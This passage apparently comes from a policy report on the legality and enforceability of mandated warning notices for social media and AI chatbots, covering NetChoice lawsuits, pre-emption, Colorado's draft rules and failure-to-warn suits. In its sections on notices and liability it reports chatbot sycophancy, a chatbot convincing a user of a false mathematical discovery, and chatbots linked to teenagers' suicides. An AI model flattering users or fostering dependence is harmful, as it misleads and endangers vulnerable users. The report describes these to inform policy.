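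### The lawsuits over social media labels

NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, has sued four states over social media warning labels. These cases are the best guide to how judges would treat a mental-health warning on a chatbot.

Colorado's law would have required platforms to give users under 18 information about social media's effects on their health. Judge William Martínez of the US District Court for the District of Colorado blocked it in November 2025, before it took effect, in *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025). Because this was a preliminary injunction, he held only that the law probably violated the First Amendment, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reported.

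The state argued that it was asking for purely factual and uncontroversial information. NetChoice replied that scholars still disagree sharply about how social media affects teenagers, and the government's own statements gave that argument some support. MediaPost's *Court Blocks Colorado Law Requiring Social Media Warning Labels* quotes a 2023 report in which then Surgeon General Vivek Murthy wrote that social media may benefit some children but could also pose "a profound risk of harm" to them.

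Martínez sided with NetChoice on this point. He held that the label did not qualify for the lenient test and that the law failed strict scrutiny, according to *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional* (Goldman, 2025). He also relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*, published by AEI, a think tank that supports the ruling, explains that this is why he applied heightened protection, as he would have for a newspaper.

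Colorado appealed, and the dispute over whether the notices are factual continued. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026) describes a brief in which attorneys general called the notices "fact-based". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, and its allies called the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026).

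NetChoice argued on appeal that Colorado could publish its own message about the risks of social media. MLex's *NetChoice says Colorado should deliver own message on social media risks* (2026) reports that NetChoice also compared the label to a government warning before a film or on a book jacket. The first argument is legally strong because the Supreme Court made the same point about California's public services in *NIFLA*. In practice, however, a poster campaign is a poor substitute for a notice that appears while someone is using the product.

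Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) by WLF, a legal foundation that had filed a brief against the law. The appeals court therefore will not settle these questions. The injunction stands, but it doesn't bind judges in other states, who may disagree with Martínez's reasoning.

Minnesota's law is broader. In its original complaint, NetChoice (2026) objects that the label appears to every user at every visit, "whether the user is seventeen or seventy". Users must acknowledge the potential for harm before they can continue, and they can never turn the label off. A platform may not add words that make the label less prominent, even to explain that the message comes from the state. In an amended complaint, NetChoice (2026) added that Minnesota had already changed the message once before the law took effect and could change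 it again without notice. Being able to change the message would help a health department keep up with new evidence or stop users from getting so used to the label that they ignore it, but it also means companies have to display statements they haven't yet seen.

Minnesota responds in its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) by comparing the platforms to cigarette companies that assured customers their products were safe while knowing otherwise. The analogy explains why a state might distrust the industry, but the legal question is whether the required statement is factual, and the evidence that smoking causes cancer is far stronger than the evidence that social media is harmful. Minnesota's better legal argument, which MLex's *Minnesota moves to dismiss amended US court challenge to social media warnings* (2026) summarises, is that the label regulates commercial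 speech. If the court agrees, the state avoids strict scrutiny.

| State | Who sees the label | Reported status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Users under 18 | Blocked since November 2025; state dropped its appeal in December 2026 |
| Minnesota | Every user, at every visit | State asked the court in July to dismiss the suit; no ruling reported |
| California | Users not shown to be adults | NetChoice sued in October; law starts on 1 January 2027 |
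| New York | Not limited to minors | NetChoice sued on 13 November; law starts on 1 January 2027 |

Minnesota's law was due to start on 1 July 2026, but the state was not enforcing it that day because of the lawsuit (MPR News, 2026). In August the state was still urging the judge to reject the challenge, arguing that there was "little risk that the Act will chill speech" (MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*, 2026). That argument does not address part of the objection, because a company can object to delivering a message it disputes even if the message never discourages it from saying anything else.

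NetChoice argues that California is forcing platforms to "act as a mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. California's wording is more cautious than Texas's was. It concedes that social media may have benefits and uses "associated with" instead of "causes", as MediaPost's *Gavin Newsom Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels* shows. The claim that social media "has not been proven safe" is more vulnerable to challenge. It is literally true, but it is also true of most activities, and many readers will take it to mean that the product is dangerous.

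The newest suit is NetChoice's challenge to New York's social media warning law. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, the group's announcement, Foster (2026) objects to "state-scripted" messages. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that the complaint relies on the Colorado injunction. The law targets features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, and lets state health officials write the label, according to Saratoga Today's *New York Bill Mandating Warning Labels on Social Media Signed Into Law*. Those officials could considerably help the state's defense by choosing a modest claim that they can document.

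### Four chatbot notices under the lenient test

No company appears to have challenged a chatbot notice law in court yet. Possible reasons are that most of the state companion laws start in 2027 and that companies have little reason to sue over a disclosure that costs almost nothing and mentions no hazard. Any forecast therefore has to rely on cases about other products. The last column below is a judgement based on those cases.

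| Notice | Purely factual and uncontroversial? | Evidence that it changes behaviour | Chance under the lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is AI" | Yes | None; one banner experiment found no effect | High, but lower if repeated often |
| "Outputs may be inaccurate" | Yes for answers to questions; doubtful for fiction and art | Very little | High |
| "May agree with you when you are wrong" | Mostly | It lowered trust but did not reliably change judgements | Uncertain |
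| "May cause emotional dependence" | No | Untested | Low |

"This is AI" is plainly factual, but it has the same weakness as the notice for unlicensed centres in *NIFLA*, which failed because the state couldn't show that anyone was confused. In defending New York's reminder, Assemblymember Alex Bores accepts that users already know they are talking to an AI, which gives up the simplest legal justification, preventing deception. The state would have to argue instead that the reminder limits attachment, and it has no trial to cite. California's rule for adults is easier to defend because it applies only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

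Repeating the notice makes it more burdensome. A court would probably accept one line at the start of a chat and perhaps a reminder every three hours. A pop-up every thirty minutes, as in the original GUARD Act, would be harder to justify if it interrupted adults who already knew what they were using.

A notice that outputs may be inaccurate is legally safe because OpenAI already displays one, so it could hardly argue in court that the statement is controversial or that a line of text is unduly burdensome. The legal risk comes from applying the notice to fiction and art, which Governor Hochul objected to. A judge might well find that warning that a short story may be inaccurate serves no legitimate purpose.

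Good evidence supports the warning about agreement, including the tests by Cheng and colleagues and OpenAI's account of its problem with sycophancy. The word "may" also keeps the claim modest. But in a quarrel, "wrong" is a moral judgement, and an operator could reasonably object that the state should not decide who behaved badly. An operator that had trained its model to disagree could add that the warning misdescribes its product.

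A legislature could answer both objections by requiring the sentence "This chatbot may agree with false statements", and only for models that do so in a standard test. That requirement would be much easier to defend, but the notice would be less useful to a man who has shouted at his sister and describes the quarrel to a chatbot, because his account may not contain a false statement.

"May cause emotional dependence" is the weakest of the four because the trials so far don't support the word "cause" for ordinary use. A company's lawyers could quote JCOTS, which supports regulation, on how little causal evidence there is. The word "may" wouldn't make the warning defensible, since Texas used "potentially" in its warning about addiction and the court still found the subject too controversial.

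A state could more safely use "Some users report that they find it hard to cut back," because people have reported this and the sentence doesn't specify a cause. The sentence in the draft dependence notice about heavier users spending less time with others would be riskier. The glyphosate ruling suggests that a court would consider the overall impression as well as each literal statement.

### Why a more useful notice can be harder to defend

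The more information the four notices give about harm, the harder they are to defend legally. "This is AI" is nearly certain to survive a legal challenge, but it gives most users no new information. A warning about dependence might help someone, but scientists still dispute the claim behind it.

Advice creates a similar problem, because the lenient test covers only facts. If a sycophancy banner told users to ask for the other person's side of a quarrel, a company could object that the state was making it tell customers how to run their lives. The Washington court that rejected the first cigarette pictures also objected to the stop-smoking hotline printed on them, for a similar reason. A drafter could reduce the risk by stating what is available instead of what the user should do, for example by writing "You can set a daily limit in settings" instead of "You should spend less time here."

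Notices about commands mostly avoid this conflict between usefulness and legality. "This will permanently delete 4,212 files in your Photos folder" is specific, uncontroversial, easy to verify, and useful when it appears. The conflict therefore comes mainly from uncertainty about how chatbots affect people, and better research could ease it. If a large trial found that a notice reduced dependence, a state would have a stronger factual claim and the evidence it needs to meet intermediate scrutiny.

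### Whether chatbot output is itself protected speech

It is unsettled whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over the Florida teenager's suicide, the company argued that its chatbot's replies were protected because users have a right to receive them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case and wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' First Amendment rights. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

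Even if a court firmly ruled that chatbot output is not speech, operators could still challenge the compelled notice. Weedkiller isn't speech either, but the glyphosate warning was blocked because the warning itself was compelled speech. The status of the output could, however, change which test a court applies. If a court treats a chatbot as a product, the notice resembles a label on a phone or a drink, and the state can argue for *Zauderer*. If a court treats the replies as expression, the operator can use NetChoice's comparison with a warning on a book jacket, and strict scrutiny becomes more likely. Martínez's use of *Moody* in the Colorado case shows how that could happen.

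The second comparison is limited because a book's author chose its sentences before anyone bought it, while an operator often doesn't know what its chatbot will write to a particular user. An operator could reply that it expresses itself through training, by deciding what kind of adviser the model should be. That argument would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the model's sycophancy was an accident. The argument is stronger for a company that publishes a detailed statement of how its model should behave and trains the model to follow it.

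Courts might also treat the product separately from its price and terms. A companion app that sells subscriptions is making a commercial offer, so a notice on its sign-up page would resemble the one in *Zauderer* much more than a banner in mid-conversation would. A sign-up notice is therefore legally safer, though a user may have forgotten it by the time it matters.

### Federal limits on state notices

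A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state notice requirement, even one that satisfies the First Amendment. Lawyers call this pre-emption. Berkeley's phone notice survived a free-speech challenge in 2019, but the next year a trial judge held that federal rules on radio-wave exposure pre-empted it.

President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't cancel a state law by itself. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too onerous. It also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that would violate the First Amendment by making AI companies disclose information, and mandatory hazard warnings are obvious candidates.

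The order asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with an exception for child safety. JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because of that exception. They may have read too much into it, since it limits only what the proposed federal law may override, and the order places no matching limit on the task force's lawsuits. A notice law confined to minors also leaves adults with less warning, although they too become dependent on chatbots.

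Congress could override state notice requirements. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the idea has since returned. The effect of a federal law would depend largely on whether it set a minimum that states could exceed or a maximum that they could not. Federal cigarette law sets a maximum, and since the 1960s it has barred states from requiring their own health statements on packs.

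The House's SAFE BOTs Act would impose duties only for minors. If a final version set a minimum, New York could keep its reminders every three hours for all users. If it set a maximum for all chatbot disclosures, adults in New York could lose their reminder without getting a federal one. If the maximum applied only to notices for minors, adults would keep the state reminder and teenagers would get the milder federal one. Congress would face the same First Amendment tests as the states, so a disputed warning would be no easier to defend in federal law.

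### The European Union's disclosure duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a duty much like the American AI disclosures. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that users learn, no later than the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. No notice is required if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that the system is an AI, so the rule is closer to California's rule for adults than to New York's repeated reminder.

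European courts give lawmakers more room to require warnings than American courts do. Companies can invoke freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but the court asks whether the measure is proportionate to its aim, and it doesn't apply the American rule that favours purely factual and uncontroversial statements. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld combined picture and text warnings that cover 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs. A European warning about dependence on chatbots would still need evidence, but a court would be less likely to strike it down because the science is unsettled. Article 50, however, requires no statement about sycophancy or dependence, and it doesn't require a second disclosure to a user who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

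## Whether the duty can be enforced

A notice law can be impossible to enforce even if courts uphold it. Enforcement depends on which companies the law covers, what it requires of them, who can detect a breach, and what the penalty is. The most detailed example is Colorado's chatbot law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to publicly accessible AI that "primarily simulates human conversation", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

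The legislature did not require detailed rules for chatbots, but the attorney general decided that they would make the duties clearer (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The state published a first draft on 11 August 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026), followed by an interim draft on 6 October and a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) credits the October draft with some constructive changes and expects final rules only shortly before the law takes effect. The August wording therefore indicates what the state wants, but companies can't yet treat it as settled.

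### Which companies the laws cover

Colorado's law is one of five that cover any bot simulating human conversation, while most of the others cover only companion bots. The table shows how both approaches apply to four products.

| Product | Companion law | Colorado's broader law |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant that a lonely user treats as a friend | Probably covered in California; arguable in New York | Covered |
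| A shop's customer-service bot | Exempt almost everywhere | Exempt if it keeps to narrow tasks |
| Companion app built on another firm's model | App maker covered | App maker covered; model's developer arguable |
| Open-weight model on a home computer | No operator to hold responsible | No operator to hold responsible |

Suppose a widower talks to ChatGPT every evening. New York's law covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't apply because it designed ChatGPT for other purposes. California's definition depends on whether the chatbot is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which OpenAI would find harder to deny because millions of people already use ChatGPT that way. Colorado's law avoids this argument.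 JCOTS, the Virginia commission, concluded that separating companions from other chatbots people use for company is not meaningful for policy, which favours Colorado's approach.

But a broad definition also covers bots that nobody is likely to depend on, so legislators add exemptions, and companies then argue over what those cover. Tobey and colleagues found exceptions for business or other narrow uses in every companion law except Hawaii's. Under Colorado's August draft, a shop's bot is exempt if it is limited to a bounded task, such as reporting an order's status or answering a billing question. Bots that follow menus or fixed rules are exempt only if they cannot produce sexual content or hold a conversation about suicide. A bot that runs on a large language model can discuss almost anything unless the shop restricts it. The draft doesn't settle whether giving a distressed customer a crisis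 number counts as a conversation about suicide, so a cautious shop might make its bot ignore the customer's distress.

An exempt shop may still have to disclose its bot under an older law. In New Jersey, anyone who uses a bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate must say so at the start, according to DLA Piper (2026). California's equivalent applies only if the seller intends to mislead the customer about the bot's identity. An inspector can check New Jersey's rule by opening a chat, but enforcing California's would require evidence of the seller's intentions.

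Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds on another's model. A two-person company might rent a model from a large developer, give it a name and a face, and sell it as a companion. Colorado's law covers the small company because it offers the service to consumers. The August draft defines making a service publicly available to include supplying it to a third party through sale or licensing, which could cover the large developer too. But the developer could reply that it supplied a model, not a conversational service, and that it doesn't control the screen where the notice must appear. For other automated systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan, the same draft requires companies in the middle of the supply chain to pass safety documents along, but the chatbot rules contain no such duty.

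Companies can settle some of the responsibility for the notice by contract, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) advised businesses to do under New York's accuracy bill. A contract can determine who pays if the notice is missing, but the state would still have to decide whom to pursue.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) exempts chatbots inside other software, such as a writing assistant in a word processor, unless they are designed to simulate companionship or encourage emotional dependence. In the August draft, the factors for judging design include whether the bot has a customisable name or avatar, whether it remembers past conversations, and whether its training "failed to address sycophantic behavior". That last factor gives companies a small reason to reduce sycophancy, which a label on every chatbot would not. But applying it would require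 the state to investigate how a company trained its model, whereas anyone can see whether a bot has an avatar.

No definition works well for open-weight models, which anyone can download. When someone runs one at home with free software, there is no operator. The developer may be abroad, and the user can delete any notice that came with the download. A state could more realistically regulate companies that package these models into ready-made apps. That would leave out technically confident people who set up their own companions, and some of these people may become dependent on the companions they set up.

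### What counts as a clear notice

Consumer law often requires notices to be "clear and conspicuous," but a company and a regulator can easily disagree about whether grey text at the foot of a screen meets that standard. Colorado's August draft would settle much of that disagreement with specific requirements. A permanent disclosure must stay visible without scrolling, clicking or hovering, be in the language of the conversation, and use text at least as large as the largest other text on the interface.

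The size rule is easy to check but probably too strict. If a chatbot's reply contains a large heading, the disclosure has to be just as large and could take up several lines on a phone. A similar text-size rule was one reason California's law on election videos failed. Colorado could set a fixed minimum size instead, which would be just as easy to check.

For adults, operators may choose between a permanent disclosure and one that appears at the start of each day's first conversation and then every three hours. To stop companies from restarting the timer whenever someone opens a new chat, the draft defines a continuous interaction as one that persists despite "temporary pauses", even across several conversations or characters. This would cover a user who switches between three companions in one evening. But it is unclear whether it would cover a girl who chats before school, after school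 and at night, because the draft sets no maximum length for a temporary pause.

An operator can avoid these questions by displaying the disclosure permanently. Many probably will, since a permanent line needs no timer and makes compliance easy to prove. But users are likely to stop noticing a permanent line sooner than any other form of disclosure.

For minors who use a product without a screen, such as a talking toy, the August draft requires a spoken disclosure that is louder than the conversation. The product must repeat it at reasonable intervals and whenever the user asks whether it is human. An inspector could measure the volume with a phone. The draft sets no fixed interval, so the state would consider whether the operator tested users' understanding and whether the message came at "meaningful points". A company with a research team could defend almost any interval on those grounds,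 but a small toymaker would have little idea which intervals would comply.

Notices for minors also depend on the operator knowing who is a minor. Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. Under the draft, they can't rely only on the age a user types in, and they can't make a government identity document the only option. They must revise the estimate when new evidence appears, such as repeated mentions of high school. This would help a fifteen-year-old who gave a false date of birth and might never see a reminder in California, but the company would have to analyse her conversations for clues to her age.

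Under the draft, an inconclusive age estimate is not a basis for treating someone as an adult. An operator unsure of many users' ages could comply most safely by showing everyone the minors' version of the disclosure. That works for "This is AI" but would work poorly for a notice that only makes sense to a teenager.

A notice that depends on a user's state of mind is harder still to define. Colorado's law requires crisis protocols, and the August draft cites clinical questionnaires as validated ways of measuring suicide risk. In those questionnaires a patient answers set questions, but a chatbot has to judge a remark such as "I can't do this any more", which may be about homework. No comparable standard exists for sycophancy, so a law requiring a notice after every dangerously flattering reply would have to define one.

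### Who can detect a breach

| Notice | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|
| Permanent banner | A screenshot |
| Timed reminder | A recording of several hours' use |
| Notice for minors only | Test accounts with different ages and habits |
| Crisis referral | Scripted conversations, company records and error rates |
| Message after a harmful reply | Company records and an agreed definition of harm |
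| Permission prompt | A test computer on which an agent tries risky commands |

Almost anyone, including a parent, a journalist or a rival company, can check whether a chatbot displays a permanent banner. But companies often show different versions of a screen to different users, so an inspector would need screenshots from several devices and accounts.

A missing crisis referral might go unnoticed until someone has been hurt, so Colorado's August draft would require operators to report figures each year. These would cover the number of crisis referrals, the total number of conversations, and the share of referrals that went to users who had actually expressed a risk of suicide or self-harm. The state could demand supporting records or a demonstration within 30 days.

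The last figure can mislead. Imagine two operators that each handle 10 million conversations a year, of which 10,000 involve a real risk.

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistaken referrals | 9,000 | 50 |
| Share of referrals that were correct | 50% | 95% |
| Share of risky conversations caught | 90% | 10% |

The strict detector looks far better on the figure Colorado would require, yet it misses nine in ten people at risk. Its operator's low number of referrals might make the state suspicious. The draft also requires operators to describe how they identify and measure failures, including missed cases, but largely lets them choose the metrics.

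Estimating the share of cases a detector misses from real conversations would take a lot of work. An auditor who read random conversations without referrals would find one missed case in about 1,100 under the strict detector and one in about 10,000 under the sensitive one. It would be easier to run several hundred scripted conversations, some openly suicidal and some ambiguous, and count the referrals. The state would have to keep changing the scripts so that companies couldn't train their detectors to recognise them.

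The August draft's reporting timetable is also flawed, because a report covering all of 2027 would be due on 1 July 2027, halfway through the year. Operators must report on crisis referrals, age estimates and sexual content, but not on how often AI disclosures appeared or what users did afterwards, so Colorado could enforce the disclosure for years without learning whether it helps anyone.

Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* reports that California now requires operators of companion chatbots available to children to document risk assessments and publish a child safety policy. A screenshot can't provide this evidence. The documents can reveal what a company knew, though the company writes them itself. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing.

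State officials may also struggle to gather evidence themselves. JCOTS points out that companies closely guard their data, testing reports and access to their products, so governments have to collect their own data, which is slow. Breaches can also be hard to detect, as with a New York City law that requires employers using automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. State auditors later reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

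A chatbot disclosure should be easier to police, since it appears on a public product and a few large companies serve most users. That advantage is weaker for small companion apps and for businesses that believe they are exempt.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that breaks the state's AI companion law. That comes to about $5.5 million a year, which would be negligible for a company the size of Google but might put a start-up out of business. Colorado's bill, as introduced, set a penalty of $1,000 per violation and treated each violation as a deceptive trade practice (Colorado General Assembly, 2026).

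The size of a per-violation penalty depends on how the law counts violations. At $1,000 per violation, an operator that leaves a disclosure off an app used by 100,000 people in Colorado could owe $1,000 if the omission counts as one violation, or $100 million if each user counts separately. Legislators could avoid both extremes by counting affected users and capping the total.

California also lets users sue. Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The New York accuracy bill would have given users no such right. The *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, would let people sue over missing disclosures. Private lawsuits could make up for weak state enforcement. They could also lead companies to display notices whenever they are unsure whether one is required,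 as has happened with California's cancer warnings, which private plaintiffs often enforce.

Crenshaw quotes a cover letter in which Colorado's attorney general's department promises to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber objects that this promise is not binding. It asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, a grace period or staggered deadlines. If the state can't move the date, it asked that companies first get a chance to correct violations. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that companies in technology, banking and other industries also complained about the timetable.

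Letting an operator add a missing banner before facing a penalty is reasonable, because the fix can be made within days and the delay probably harms few people. But it also gives careless companies a reason to wait until someone complains. The case for this leniency is much weaker for crisis referrals, because a correction comes too late for the person the detector missed.

Some parents think Colorado's law is already too lenient. They object that duties to take "reasonable measures" or "technically feasible measures" leave too much to the technology companies (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*). A banner requirement is easier to enforce than those duties, but preventing a chatbot from encouraging dependence would do more for a child than telling her that it is AI.

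States and federal agencies have also acted without relying on notice laws. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and inform users and parents about the risks. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's general consumer-protection and privacy laws. Such laws let a state challenge a company's whole conduct, though a case under a notice law is simpler because it concerns only whether a required sentence is missing.

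### Lawsuits for failure to warn

A company can be liable for failing to warn even if no statute requires a notice. The details vary by state, but an injured person generally has to prove that:

- the company supplied a product with a danger it knew or should have known about
- ordinary users would not have recognised the danger
- the company gave no adequate warning of it
- a proper warning would probably have prevented the injury

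Software companies often argue that they provide a service or publish ideas rather than supply a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway allowed product liability claims to continue in 2025 to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A claim about missing warnings fits that distinction fairly well, because a company can warn users about how its chatbot behaves without censoring its replies.

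The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that the company knew of risks that users and parents could not have foreseen. They argued that adequate warnings would have made Adam more sceptical of ChatGPT and let his parents monitor or prevent his use of it. A banner inside Adam's private chat might have done neither, so their argument better supports warning parents before a child signs up. Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery, also sued OpenAI, in November 2025.

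Plaintiffs will likely find it difficult to prove that a warning would have mattered. Some states presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning, but California courts have declined to do so. A company could cite the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which banners about sycophancy did not reliably change what people thought of their own conduct. The same evidence could help a plaintiff who claims the design was defective, because it suggests that a label is not an adequate substitute for a less sycophantic model.

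Chatbot companies already use notices in their defence. Responding to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI cited terms that tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth, and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Character.AI displayed a reminder that everything its characters say is made up, but was still sued in *Garcia*. A court could find such notices inadequate if the chatbot contradicted them, for example by claiming to be a real person.

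Character.AI and Google settled several families' lawsuits, including *Garcia*, so those cases will not establish whether the reminder was adequate. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury considering a similar claim about social media found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent toward a young woman and had failed to warn users adequately about their platforms. That verdict does not bind judges in chatbot cases, but it shows that a jury can accept a failure-to-warn claim about software.

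Displaying a mandatory label would usually help a company in a lawsuit but not fully protect it. Courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but accept that the rule may be only a minimum. In 2009 the US Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug maker over an inadequate warning even though the FDA had approved the label. Congress can provide much stronger protection, as it did for cigarette makers.

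Colorado law helps companies more than most states' laws do. If a product complied with an applicable state or federal standard, a court there presumes that the product was not defective and that the manufacturer was not negligent, though the injured person can rebut the presumption. An operator that displayed Colorado's AI disclosure could invoke this presumption. A user who became dependent on the chatbot could answer that "This is AI" does not warn about dependence. The presumption would be harder to rebut if a future law prescribed a weak dependence warning and the operator displayed it exactly as written.

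Omitting a required notice can also hurt a company in injury lawsuits. Colorado presumes a product is defective if it violated an applicable standard and the violation caused the injury, and courts elsewhere may treat such a violation as evidence of negligence. A missing notice could therefore cost an operator far more in a lawsuit over a death than in statutory penalties. To keep companies that do comply exposed to liability, legislators could copy the clause in California's social media law that bars a company from using the label as a defence.

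## Whether companies and users would accept the notice

The last premise of the argument for a mandate is that companies and users can bear the burdens of a notice. A company might have to pay to build the notice and interrupt its users, who might then use the chatbot less. Its reputation might also suffer, and it might face lawsuits in which plaintiffs call the notice an admission of a hazard. For users, the burden is mostly lost time and annoyance.

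### What a notice would cost

| Cost | Permanent banner | Pop-up or other interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Building it | Very small | Larger, especially if it needs a timer or an estimate of the user's age |
| Interrupting users | Almost none | A few seconds or more each time |
| Lost use | Probably small | Potentially large, because it gives people a moment to leave |
| Lost reputation | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
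| Legal exposure | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

Interruptions vary widely in how much time they take. A user who spends five seconds a day dismissing a pop-up loses about half an hour a year. California's social media label could take about ten hours a year from a teenager who uses a platform for five hours a day.

How much a company loses when people use its chatbot less depends on how it makes money. A company that sells advertising loses revenue when people chat less, while one that charges a flat monthly fee saves the computing cost of the replies it doesn't generate and loses money only if the user cancels. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and that it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. By that measure, a break reminder does OpenAI no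 harm if the user comes back the next day. A warning that makes users trust the chatbot less could do more harm, and in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, explicit warnings slightly reduced people's wish to use the chatbot again.

A notice that outputs may be inaccurate is unlikely to damage a company's reputation. A warning that some people come to depend on the chatbot could worry parents, and if the company posted it voluntarily, a plaintiff could cite it to show that the company knew of the danger. A mandate reduces both problems because the legislature chooses the words and competitors have to display them too.

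### What companies already show

Companies have volunteered several notices, mostly ones that require little of them. ChatGPT has a footer warning that it can make mistakes. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* tells users that Gemini "will make mistakes" and is not a doctor or lawyer, but people have to open a help page to read it.

OpenAI introduced break reminders on 4 August 2025. The pop-up reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither label mentions stopping. OpenAI promised to keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear so that they feel natural. A law that fixed the interval between reminders would take away that control, which may matter more to the company than the cost of the pop-up.

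In a blunter notice, Character.AI tells users to "treat everything it says as fiction" and not to rely on the chatbot for facts or advice, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies. But someone can treat a character as fictional and still depend on it. The company also notifies users after an hour on the platform and asks whether they want to continue, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

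In October 2025, Character.AI went beyond notices and announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, starting with a limit of two hours a day (Fortune, 2025). The company attributed the decision partly to questions from regulators, so its notices had evidently not settled the regulators' concerns.

Google relies more on design than on reminders to protect users under 18. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes measures to prevent Gemini from acting as a companion to minors or using language that expresses needs. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* adds that its models may not claim to be sentient or simulate romance with minors. Neither document mentions a timed reminder, but Gemini does show a notice with a direct link to a hotline if it detects a possible suicidal crisis. The option to seek professional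 help then stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

Google speaks most frankly about attachment in its advice to parents of children under 13. It warns that Gemini can feel like a human and asks parents to help the child understand that Gemini is "not a person to confide in". A legislature that wanted a notice about dependence could ask why Google does not also tell the child this.

### Medical disclaimers that disappeared

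A company can withdraw a voluntary notice at any time. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 health questions to language models three times each and counted how many answers stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
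|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

These averages make the decline look steadier than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the nine models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, so the other eight must have averaged only a little over 1%, and most companies' disclaimers had almost disappeared. The disclaimers were also poorly matched to the danger, appearing across all years in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions.

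Sharma and colleagues could not determine why disclaimers became rarer. In their tests on medical images, more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers, so developers may have thought them less necessary. The researchers also accessed the models through programming interfaces, which do not show the footers that ordinary users see. Some of the warnings may have moved from the answers to those footers.

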